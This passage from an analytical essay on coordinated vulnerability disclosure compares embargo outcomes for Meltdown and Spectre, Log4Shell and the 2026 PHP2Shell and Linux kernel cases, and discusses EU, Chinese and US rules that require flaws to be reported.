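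Intel replied that telling operators of critical infrastructure would not have produced defences any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. It also judged that most industrial control systems faced little risk, because they do not run untrusted programs. Intel's argument is good on the question of who can write a fix, but weaker for companies that have to install it, because those that must test patches at length face more risk if they are told late. Thune and Representative Greg Walden made this point in a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018).

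Intel said it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, when the embargo on Meltdown and Spectre was due to end. But notice planned for the end of an embargo comes too late if the embargo ends early. Manion observed that a Microsoft programme gave qualified governments five days' warning of flaws, and that Meltdown and Spectre leaked six days early.

#### How outsiders worked it out

Linux developers make their changes in public, so they could not prepare the Meltdown defence in secret, but its purpose was partly hidden. Researchers at Graz University of Technology had already published a patch called KAISER to stop a different, less serious attack, and did not know at the time that it would also help against Meltdown, according to the Taipei Times (2018). An outsider could therefore read the new code without learning that it was meant to stop Meltdown.

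The developers' haste was harder to explain, and Willison (2018) quoted one observer who thought the change had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". Manion said that public information had begun to appear in November, and he thought a case of this size was unlikely to stay secret through a long embargo. On 3 January, Google (2018) published early because of press reports and growing speculation.

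In *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, Schneier thought vulnerabilities were harder to keep secret when chipmakers, computer makers and application companies all have to help deliver the fix. With Spectre and Meltdown, though, outsiders got their best clue from one participant's visible work. Excluding a few cautious government agencies did not hide that work.

Manion judged the process "reasonably successful" because large companies had updates that protected many users at once. He also thought the participants had worried too much about leaks. CERT/CC would have told more organisations and accepted the extra risk of leaks. Faults in the patches partly support his view. Some Windows updates stopped computers with AMD processors from starting, and an early one for Windows 7 mistakenly let any user take complete control of the machine. More testers might have caught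 some of these faults, though Manion also blamed the complexity of the underlying vulnerabilities. The updates also slowed computers down, and he advised operators of industrial systems to do significant testing before installing them.

### Log4Shell, 2021

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. Vulnerable versions treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to fetch and run code from another computer. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log such text, for example by typing it into a search box whose contents the program recorded.

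An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4j flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), Apache considered an embargo impractical because so many products contained Log4j. The arithmetic supports this judgement, since with a thousand parties, even a 0.5% risk of a leak from each makes a leak almost certain. There was also no list of the affected products.

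Apache discussed the fix publicly from 29 November, added it to its code on 5 December and tagged a test version the next day, but it still had not warned users with a security advisory. On 9 December the Alibaba engineer told Apache that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly hidden picture of an exploit. Apache released its fix on 10 December, earlier than planned.

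The Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, could not establish how BoundaryX had learned of the flaw. It thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the test version, because the company's post analysed that version. For 11 days, attackers could have read the proposed fix while users had no reason to look for it. The earliest known use of the flaw, on 1 and 2 December, looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's original example. The Board found no other use before 9 December.

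After that, attackers moved quickly. One company saw a surge in scanning within two hours, and five days later Cloudflare was counting 400 attempted attacks per second. Many security teams first heard about the flaw on Twitter. A single US government department spent 33,000 hours responding. (Press reports that China penalised Alibaba for telling Apache first raised a separate question about national reporting laws.)

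Users gained little from the 15 days of near-secrecy. It helped that Apache had a fix almost ready when the news broke, but most organisations then had to find every product that contained Log4j and wait for each maker to release an update. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It was also somewhat surprised to find that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, although nobody had collected reliable figures.

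### The five cases side by side

| Case | Early knowledge | Late or no notice | Planned silence | Actual silence | How it ended | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS, 2008 | Small group of DNS engineers | Most network operators | Details withheld for about a month after the patches | 13 days after the patches | Public guesses and an accidental post | Good: patches came before details |
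| Heartbleed, 2014 | Google, OpenSSL, CloudFlare, Akamai, Facebook | Amazon, Yahoo, most distributors | 8 days after OpenSSL heard | 6 days | Second discovery | Good for some large sites, small elsewhere |
| KRACK, 2017 | Makers of tested products, then most manufacturers | Few manufacturers | About 6 weeks, later 94 days | 94 days, despite OpenBSD's patch | Publication on the planned date | Fairly good |
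| Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–2018 | Chipmakers, large software and cloud companies | US-CERT, CERT/CC, OpenBSD, FreeBSD until December | 222 days | 216 days | Inference from Linux patches, press reports | Good in large clouds, mixed elsewhere |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | Alibaba Cloud, Apache | Nearly everyone | No formal embargo | 15 days | WeChat post, possibly based on public code | Small |

There is no good evidence that a participant deliberately broke a promise of silence in any of these cases, though the accidental DNS post came closest. Telling fewer people would not have stopped Codenomicon from finding Heartbleed, or hidden the Linux and Log4j changes from people who could read code. For flaws like these, shortening the embargo or keeping the fix out of public view would have reduced the risk more. Keeping the circles small also harmed the distributors, agencies and companies outside them.

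These five famous cases are a biased sample, because embargoes that hold without incident, like many of those CERT/CC has run, seldom attract much attention.

### Who deserves early notice

Manion proposed notifying companies in the order of the supply chain. The makers of the faulty component are told first, because they can repair it. Companies that build it into their products are told next, and any with a policy of short embargoes can be told shortly before publication. In rare cases, coordinators should also tell major service providers and operators of critical infrastructure, so that people can still download the patches and get accurate advice.

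The leak formula gives a rough way to decide whether to add one more party. Suppose a leak would expose every user for 14 days before a fix was ready, and early notice would let a company protect its own customers 7 days sooner. If the company has a 0.5% chance of leaking, telling it adds an average of 0.07 days of exposure for every user. It also reduces exposure by 7 days for each of the company's customers, so telling the company is worthwhile if it serves more than 1% of users.

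This calculation favours large companies. CloudFlare would easily qualify for early notice, but a hosting firm with 0.05% of users would not, even though a thousand such firms would together serve half of all users. Unangst also objected that a company can attract customers by advertising its early access, and its larger size then becomes a reason to give it even earlier access.

FIRST, which wrote its guidelines with the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, does not suggest a maximum number of participants or a formula for choosing them. It lists companies' desire for a competitive advantage as one cause of poor coordination, and asks companies to cooperate with their peers to protect shared customers. It recommends a "reasonable embargo period" unless clear evidence shows that the flaw is already public. It also recommends a coordinator when the finder has too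 many companies to handle, and a lead coordinator if there are several. Groups that share secrets could expel members who leak them.

Deciding whether and when to tell governments is especially hard. Manion would have told the US government, and possibly others, about Meltdown and Spectre sooner, but he acknowledged that governments are both customers and regulators, and that companies would have to choose which ones to tell. He suggested giving early notice only to governments that a company trusts to keep the embargo and use the information only for defence. A company that sells worldwide may find it awkward to say which governments it trusts.

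For flaws that affect many companies, FIRST describes a way to avoid part of this choice. The maintainer tells everyone at once that a fix is coming, naming the product, the worst possible damage and the release date, but not the type of flaw or the code that will change. OpenSSL did this on 28 April 2016, five days before it released fixes for several serious flaws. This gave small firms as much time as large ones to find affected machines and schedule staff. Kaminsky's 2008 announcement also withheld the details, but by then anyone could examine the patches. OpenSSL gave notice before releasing its patches, so outsiders knew only that a large library contained flaws to find.

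## Three multi-party cases of 2026: Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and PHP2Shell

Three disclosures between April and October 2026 involved flaws that many organisations had to repair. Copy Fail and Dirty Frag were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. PHP2Shell was a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Linux distributors got no private warning of Copy Fail and a few hours' warning of Dirty Frag. For PHP2Shell, distributors and hosting companies had time to prepare, and the flaws stayed secret until shortly before the planned disclosure date.

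### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Both kernel flaws let someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take complete control of it. An attacker first needs access to the machine, so such flaws matter most on shared machines or as the second step of a longer attack.

Theori, a security company whose AI tool had helped find Copy Fail, reported it to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. Developers added the fix to the public kernel code on 1 April, and Theori published the details and a working exploit on 29 April. By then, nobody had notified distributors through the linux-distros list. The kernel's security team leaves that step to the reporter. Openwall's rules for the list require a fix to exist first, and this one had existed for four weeks.

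The newest kernels already had the fix, but most distributions ship older ones, and adapting a fix to them takes work. On 29 April the distributors could only start that work and tell users how to switch off the affected part of the kernel. Copy Fail mainly shows a problem with the order of events, because anyone who studied kernel changes closely had 28 days to notice the fix, while the distributors that had to deliver it to users did not know it was urgent. The case is little evidence of whether distributors can keep a secret.

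Hyunwoo Kim, the security researcher who reported Dirty Frag, did tell the distributors. He sent the details to the linux-distros mailing list on 7 May, and the list agreed to a five-day embargo. Within hours, outsiders had published an exploit for one of the two flaws involved. Kim then released his own account, since keeping the details secret no longer protected anyone, and distributors had to tell users about a flaw before they had fixed packages ready.

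Five days was short even by the list's standards, but it was still too long. A proposed fix for one flaw was already public, and the outsiders probably worked out the flaw from that. If so, a smaller or more trustworthy list would have made no difference. Outsiders had worked out Meltdown and probably Log4Shell the same way, but that took them days or weeks.

### PHP2Shell: a weakness without a deadline

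The PHP developers avoided that mistake and kept their fix out of public code. Their trouble began much earlier.

PHP limits the memory each visitor's request can use. If a request reached that limit, or failed in certain other ways, at the wrong moment, PHP could leave damaged or outdated data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could exploit this to run code on the server without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the two flaws are in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request uses.

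Researchers had come close to the problem several times. *php2shell*, an account by Calif, the security company that reported the flaws, traces the idea to 2004, when Stefan Esser found an attack based on PHP's memory limit but withheld his exploit because he considered it too dangerous to release. In 2020 someone reported a seemingly harmless bug that occurred when PHP ran out of memory. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab did PHP's first external audit in years. While fixing one of the problems Quarkslab reported, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the more serious of the two flaws.

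The developers thought an attack might be possible but could not find one. They drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, creating a new way to crash servers, or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team decided by consensus, and its members feared shipping the wrong fix. Work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that pays several of the developers, calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making process and lack of resources. The team has since begun to allow majority decisions.

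The developers had found the weakness themselves, so no outside finder set a disclosure deadline in 2024. In terms of Arora and colleagues' model, they faced definite disruption from any fix and only a vague loss from waiting. A deadline might have forced a choice, though not necessarily a good one. Without a demonstrated attack, extension authors would have had little reason to accept the disruption.

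Earlier in 2026, the Foundation had arranged for Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, to scan PHP. Calif did not expect to find anything critical, because it believed every AI lab had already examined PHP extensively. It began its own audit on 30 July under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). Calif's researchers asked questions based on Esser's old work and had their first result within days.

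On 11 August, Calif reported an attack and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause. The cloud security company Wiz reported more ways to reach it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported others on 18 September. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, includes the security company Trail of Bits among those that found the flaws, while the PHP Foundation says only that Trail of Bits has been auditing PHP more recently. Greig also notes that Calif credited another researcher with the original discovery and exploit.

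So a weakness that specialists could not exploit in 2024 had at least two finders on a single day in 2026. Maintainers often postpone a repair because nobody can show an attack. That is a reasonable use of scarce time when attackers' skills change slowly, but in this case the tools for exploiting the unchanged weakness had improved.

### What the PHP team did in 71 days

The official release came 71 days after Calif's report, 19 days before a standard 90-day deadline would have expired. From 11 August, the fix was the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation.

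Volker Dusch, who handled much of the communication, told Barnes (2026) in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that the faulty pattern could occur in many places, and that missing one would have meant another emergency release. Three developers whom the Foundation pays full time worked on PHP's code day and night. Unlike unpaid maintainers, they could drop their other tasks. The wider security team still had a backlog. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, published a week before the release, Daubois (2026) counted 15 published CVEs and 106 closed reports since 1 July, with more still waiting.

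The PHP project publishes source code, and most users install packages that others build from it, so Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and the maintainers of PHP's official Docker images also had to prepare the fix. A Docker image bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and other companies build their own images on top of the official ones. The PHP team also helped coordinate fixes for versions it no longer supports, and OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP developers did not know.

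Cloudflare and similar companies received information for a different purpose. They run web application firewalls, which block requests that look like attacks before they reach a website. With rules ready before release day, they could protect sites whose owners were slow to update. This was a good use of early notice, since one firewall company can protect many small sites that would never qualify for a private warning.

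Close to 100 vendors were eventually working towards the same date, according to Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board. By the leak formula, a 0.5% risk of a leak from each vendor would mean a 39% risk of at least one leak, though not all of them knew for the whole period. Chainguard, which supplies hardened software images, received the full details only four days before publication.

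### The last six days

The embargo came apart between 16 and 21 October. Times are in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | One of the original researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP, and Chainguard finds the flaw that night |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details; an Amazon decoy server records an attack attempt |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE IDs begin to circulate online |
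| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack |
| 21 October, 02:00 to 08:00 | Amazon's decoys record more attempts, apparently from several attackers |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed builds |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled time of the official release |

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, described the company's discovery on LinkedIn. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports his account in detail. Lorenc said that Chainguard used its own tools and a leading AI model, with a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Chainguard already knew that PHP contained something worth finding, so this was not a blind rediscovery. But the hint covered a whole programming language, and the search took one night. Project Zero's view that a product's name alone does not help attackers is harder to believe when the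 hint also suggests that the flaw is serious and the searcher has a strong model.

The attempt on 17 October is more troubling because nobody knows who made it. Amazon runs decoy servers, or honeypots, to record attacks. In a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), Amazon said the attempt came through a commercial anonymisation network and probably came from a malicious actor. It could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw. Someone may have leaked it, or the attacker may have found it independently, as several defenders had.

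The public leak on 20 October was an accident. A user of the forum Hacker News posted the two CVE IDs and wrote that they were for severe PHP flaws that would let attackers take over servers. The user later apologised, saying they had meant to alert people who follow PHP's release cycle. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user had not known of any embargo. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that disclosure of both flaws was coming.

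The post contained no technical details and gave the severity score as 10 instead of 9.2. It gave 22 October as the release date. Poireault treats this as another error, but the PHP Foundation places the leak two days before its target, so 22 October was probably still the planned date when the post appeared. In response, the PHP team announced the coming release and moved it up to 21 October. Constantin (2026) explains in *A structural failure* that the team did not release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it, and many users would have had no easy way to update.

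Five hours after the first leak, Calif made the mistake of posting a video that showed the attack working against real targets. The company deleted it, but copies spread. According to Greig, the Foundation said the video revealed more about the flaws and "accelerated development" of attempts to reproduce the attack. Through that evening the Foundation's staff examined several supposed exploits and found none that worked. Some of those on social media were misleading. Dusch told Barnes that several he checked worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP and did nothing to the official Docker image.

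### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard had the fix in advance so that its users could update when the flaws became public. At 07:41 on 21 October, more than six hours ahead of schedule, it published images containing the fix. Anyone, including attackers, could download and study them.

Lorenc apologised for the added stress but defended the decision, saying that his company had found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort, and that much about the coming fix was already public. He also said that by Tuesday night several vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed seeing exploits in the wild. He reads the rules of coordinated disclosure as allowing early release once there is evidence of such exploitation. He made the decision after a video call with other researchers, and said he told the group at once.

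Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, replied that this was false. He wrote that there were "no confirmed exploits" and that the vendors had reported "people probing, trying to exploit". He added that the participants had reviewed the embargo repeatedly as news came in, and that Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team. As Barnes points out, neither man said exactly whom Chainguard told, or when. Both could be right if Lorenc told other vendors but not the PHP developers.

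Their disagreement about exploits is partly about definitions. Probing means sending requests to learn whether a server might be vulnerable. An attempted exploitation is an actual attack, whether or not it works. A confirmed compromise means that the attacker's code ran on the target. Lorenc seems to have counted attempts as exploits in the wild, while Adermann counted only successes. The PHP team's public notice did not settle the matter, because the team reserved the right to release early if "evidence of active exploitation" appeared, and a failed attack could arguably be such evidence.

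Barnes sides with the Foundation and argues that an embargo means nothing if probing can end it, because someone is always probing. This is fair for ordinary internet scanning but weaker here, since attackers aiming at two specific secret flaws must have known something about them. Amazon recorded such attempts from about 02:00 on 21 October, more than five hours before Chainguard's release, so the first ones cannot have relied on Chainguard's images. But Amazon could not say whether any would have worked on a real system.

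A simple calculation helps to show what Chainguard would have needed to know. Suppose its builds protect a share *s* of the servers that run PHP. Over the six hours, each unpatched server has a risk *r* of compromise, and publishing the builds adds an extra risk *d* for every server without them. The early release prevents harm in proportion to *s* × *r* and causes harm in proportion to (1 − *s*) × *d*. It is worthwhile overall only if

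*d* / *r* < *s* / (1 − *s*)

If Chainguard supplied 1% of PHP servers (an invented figure), its release would reduce total harm only if it raised the risk to everyone else by less than about 1%. That could be true if attackers already had a reliable exploit, because they would then learn almost nothing from the fixed builds. All three of Lorenc's reasons support that view. But the best evidence that morning was that nobody had seen attackers with a working exploit. In that case, the builds could have helped attackers a lot, while Chainguard's customers would have gained little from getting the fix six hours early.

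Lorenc's offer of the builds to everyone helped slightly, although few companies could have switched suppliers within a few hours. It would have been better to take the evidence to the PHP team and press it to release early for all users. The team had promised to consider an early release, and it knew which distributors were ready. During KRACK, OpenBSD at least had the finder's reluctant consent before it shipped its patch.

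Chainguard was still free to leave a voluntary embargo, and a company that believes attacks have begun has a duty to its own customers. But the nearly 100 vendors had no agreed test for when to stop waiting. If each vendor can use its own test, the one least willing to wait sets the release date for everyone.

### From attempts to confirmed compromise

The PHP team released the fixed versions on 21 October, at 14:00 by most accounts. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) gives the time as 13:40, citing the EU's cybersecurity agency. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October and the start of mass activity to shortly after the release.

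A few days later, Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, recorded attackers' code running on one of his honeypots, which used PHP 8.4.26, the last version in its series before the fix. This was the first proof that attackers had succeeded, though it did not show that anyone had been harmed.

On 25 October the security company Dream found evidence of what appeared to be a Chinese campaign, carried out with help from AI, that had taken complete control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment affiliated with the US government. The attackers used PHP2Shell to get in and a separate kernel flaw to gain full control. Flaws such as Copy Fail can also be used for this second step. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported what seems to be the same campaign, with 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries.

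No public evidence shows a successful attack before the official release. One could have gone undetected, because a careful intruder with a secret exploit would try to leave no trace. But many security companies were looking for one, and they found only attempts before the release.

### What the silence bought, and what the last two days cost

The 71 days were clearly worthwhile for servers on supported versions of PHP. If Calif had published on 11 August, the owners of most of the world's websites would have faced a public attack and waited weeks for a patch. Instead, packages and firewall rules were ready when the details appeared, and by 22 October the hosting company DreamHost had updated its entire network. After Log4Shell, by contrast, most organisations began to look for affected products only once attacks were under way.

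It is less certain how much harm these preparations prevented. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, judged that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass website hacks, but this was partly because the flaw was hard to exploit. Steve Bagley, a computer scientist who explained it on the video channel Computerphile, said that the attack depends on reaching the same part of the server repeatedly, according to a summary that Tsai quotes. This is easy on a quiet test machine, but on a busy website other visitors' requests get in the way. Wiz saw only a limited number of attempts and no public exploit that worked against any target, although some of its partners privately had exploits that worked against many.

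The time did not produce a complete fix either. Two days after the release, another PHP flaw became public. Dusch considered it less serious, and a setting that the PHP team had already recommended blocked it. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 19 November that PHP was about to fix it. The updates released that day covered seven critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Nothing suggests that bringing the release forward by a day caused that mistake. The team had by then been working on the code for ten weeks.

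The leaks of the last two days mainly caused lost time and downtime. Distributors lost a day of packaging, and Ondřej Surý, a volunteer who builds PHP packages, had to prepare his packages after the date moved. Hundreds of websites, including government ones, went offline on 21 October. Some owners would have taken their sites down for any flaw this severe, but many did so before the patches existed, in response to warnings issued earlier because of the leak. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, had advised organisations to consider isolating systems they could not patch immediately.

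Those warnings also did some good. Once the CVE IDs were out, the PHP team publicly announced the release date and time and the severity of the flaws, but withheld the details. This let firms outside the embargo prepare too, as OpenSSL's notice did in 2016. The team had already planned an announcement, so the leak mainly took away its control over the timing. Chainguard's images were the more dangerous disclosure because they contained the fix, but no one has shown that an attacker used them in the six hours before the official release.

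## Laws that require flaws to be reported to governments

In the PHP2Shell case, the finders and the PHP developers chose their own dates, but the law sets a deadline for companies that sell software in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours when attackers are using a flaw in their products. China has required companies to report flaws since 2021, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The US mostly leaves private finders alone, but its agencies follow a set procedure when they find flaws themselves.

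### The EU's 24-hour warning

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get Ready* that companies mostly shared information about flaws voluntarily before the act.

The European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) requires manufacturers to report a flaw when they learn of reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. Finding a flaw does not trigger this duty, and an explanatory note to the article exempts flaws that people discover through good-faith testing.

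Suppose a phone maker uses the image library from the first example. At 09:00 on a Monday it learns that attackers have used the library's flaw to break into customers' phones.

1. By 09:00 on Tuesday it must send an early warning, which need contain little more than the fact of the attack and the EU countries where it sells the phone.
2. By 09:00 on Thursday it must describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any steps users can take to protect themselves.
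3. Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it must send a final report on the flaw's severity, the fix and anything it knows about the attackers. If the fix takes 20 days, the final report is due by day 34.

The phone maker files each notice once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The notice goes to ENISA and to the national incident response team of the country where the company makes its security decisions. That team forwards it to its counterparts in the other countries where the phone is sold. The library's unpaid maintainer, who sells nothing, generally has no duty to report.

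The company must also tell affected users about the flaw, and the national team may do so if the company is too slow. This could end an embargo early, because a company that has promised other companies to keep the flaw secret for another week may have to warn its customers before then.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lets a national team delay forwarding a notice if sharing it would do more harm than good and another condition is met, such as the company expecting a fix within 72 hours or the notice containing enough detail to build an attack. A team acting as coordinator can also wait until the parties agree to wider disclosure. These delays don't give the company more time to file.

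#### What counts as exploitation

Dan Lorenc of Chainguard and Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation disagreed about whether attempted attacks on PHP counted as exploitation. The answer also determines when the EU's 24-hour reporting period begins. The explanatory note describes a security breach that resulted from an attacker's use of the flaw, which favours Adermann's narrower reading that attempts alone don't count. The attempts on Amazon's decoy servers therefore probably would not have started the reporting period, but the 25 compromised servers that Dream found probably would have, for a manufacturer that knew of them and sold a product containing the flaw.

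The PHP developers themselves had no duty to report at the time. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the duty will apply from 11 December 2027 to open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that support open-source projects.

#### Enforcement and amendments

The duty covers products already on the market, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) notes that it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. Fines can eventually reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) interprets the Act as allowing fines only from December 2027, but no authority had confirmed this. Small companies will not be fined for missing the 24-hour warning deadline, and stewards will not be fined for any violation.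 A correction in July 2025 made these exemptions cover late reports.

Lawmakers had not changed the reporting deadlines by late October 2026. They were still considering the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws that could change how companies file reports. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the European Parliament was expected to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council.

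### China's 48-hour report

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2021. They require makers of network products, a broad category of software and hardware, to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Makers must report a flaw even if nobody has exploited it and no fix exists.

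The rules also generally prohibit finders from publishing a flaw before its maker has released a fix. If finders think earlier publication is necessary, they have to assess it with the maker and report to the authorities. They may not publish tools built to exploit flaws. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) highlighted a further ban on giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

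A researcher in China therefore cannot credibly threaten to publish on day 90. The researcher also cannot readily ask a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC for help, because CERT/CC does not make the product.

#### The Alibaba penalty

An Alibaba Cloud engineer reported Log4Shell to Apache on 24 November 2021, less than three months after the rules took effect. The rules allowed this, since Apache makes Log4j. But in December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its programme for sharing cyber threat information, because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

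Alibaba may not have broken the two-day rule. Mok's *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021) describes the duties as those of product providers, and Alibaba had found the flaw in somebody else's product. But Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) places the two-day duty on network operators, which could include a cloud company. Alibaba reportedly lost a partnership rather than being fined. Even so, other Chinese companies had good reason to tell the ministry about any serious flaw they found, whoever made the product.

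If Alibaba had reported within two days, the ministry would have known by 26 November, about two weeks before Apache released its fix. The ministry could have used that time to protect Chinese networks or break into foreign ones.

### How US agencies decide what to keep

Intelligence agencies look for flaws they can use to spy. Telling the maker about a flaw protects the country's own computers, but the agency eventually loses the access the flaw gave it. The US government weighs these interests in its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter the White House published in November 2017.

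An agency submits a flaw if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs the secretariat, circulates the submission, and other agencies have five business days to say whether the flaw concerns them. Those that say it does then discuss whether to disclose it. If they cannot agree, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by vote if necessary. Its members include the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments and the CIA.

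The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence and how likely others are to find it. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it aims to tell the maker within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw secret, the board reconsiders it each year.

The process does not cover every flaw, because an agency that obtained one from a contractor or a foreign partner may have agreed to restrict its disclosure. Outsiders also cannot check how the board balances disclosing flaws against keeping them secret. The Director of National Intelligence reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten they had earlier decided to keep secret, but did not publish the number they still held.

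| | EU | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturers | Makers of network products, and in practice perhaps other finders | Government agencies |
| Trigger | Evidence of a malicious exploit | Learning of the flaw | Finding a flaw that is not publicly known |
| Time allowed | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix or workaround | 48 hours | No fixed period for the whole decision |
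| Recipient | National response teams and ENISA | Industry ministry | Other agencies, then perhaps the maker |
| Publication | Manufacturer must inform affected users | Generally not before a fix | Only if the agencies choose disclosure |

### Whether governments should hold unfixed flaws

Critics object that a collection of unfixed flaws is worth stealing. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, calls the EU's new register "an extraordinary target". In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a stolen NSA attack that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but in May the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

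In the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), France, Germany and four other states also warned that collecting incident reports from 27 countries in one place would endanger national security. They were opposing part of the Digital Omnibus, not the existing platform, but that platform holds information at least as sensitive. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* that more than a dozen states later supported a compromise with separate national entry points.

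A flaw in a product sold throughout the EU could reach 27 national teams and ENISA. If each had a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 13% under the leak formula. A break-in at the shared platform could expose many flaws at once.

But the notices contain less than critics sometimes imply. The first can omit technical details, and the second only has to describe the flaw in general terms. These limits are less reassuring now that Chainguard has found the PHP flaw in one night from a hint.

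Governments might also use the reports for spying. B2B Cyber Security's *China Unternehmen müssen Schwachstellen melden* describes a report by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, which warns that China controls hacking groups that could use the flaws immediately. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of zero-days. The timing is consistent with that, but outsiders cannot tell where a particular zero-day came from, and the hackers could already find their own.

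The case for reporting is that hospitals, power companies and other essential services need to protect themselves before a fix exists. A national team that knows about an attack can tell them to disconnect a device or look for signs of a break-in. The manufacturer may not know which of its customers run essential services, and may prefer to keep the attack quiet.

This argument is much stronger for flaws already under attack. At least one attacker already knows about them, so a leak would add more attackers, while a warning can stop break-ins in progress. If no attacker has found a flaw, a leak could start the attacks. Because the EU requires reports only of flaws that are being exploited, its register is safer than China's and more useful to defenders for its size. However, governments don't receive reports of dangerous flaws that nobody has exploited yet. They would not have learned about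 Meltdown and Spectre any sooner under the EU rule, because no one knew of any attacks.

### When flaws arrive by the thousand

Suppose AI models find 5,000 flaws in products sold in both China and the EU, and attackers exploit 1% of them. Chinese law would require a report on every flaw within 48 hours, while EU law would require reports on only the 50 exploited flaws, with up to three notices for each. If attackers exploited 20% of the flaws, EU law would require reports on 1,000 of them, or up to 3,000 notices.

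The EU platform is not ready for the larger number of notices. ENISA has not yet provided a way to file them automatically, so someone has to enter each one by hand. A representative can file only 20 until the national team verifies their link to the manufacturer. If the platform goes down, companies must wait until it is back up to file.

So far, the number of flaws known to be exploited seems manageable. ComplexDiscovery counted 19 additions to CISA's public list of exploited flaws between 26 August and 4 September 2026, or about two a day. The list leaves out attacks CISA does not know about, and EU companies may have to report some flaws that never appear on it.

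In China, the number of flaws reported to the ministry rises with the number found, so AI discovery makes its collection larger even if attacks do not increase. Officials may be unable to warn anyone about most of these flaws. A larger collection would also be more useful to a spy or thief who obtained it, because one good flaw can be enough for an attack.

#### Do AI agents break the EU scheme?

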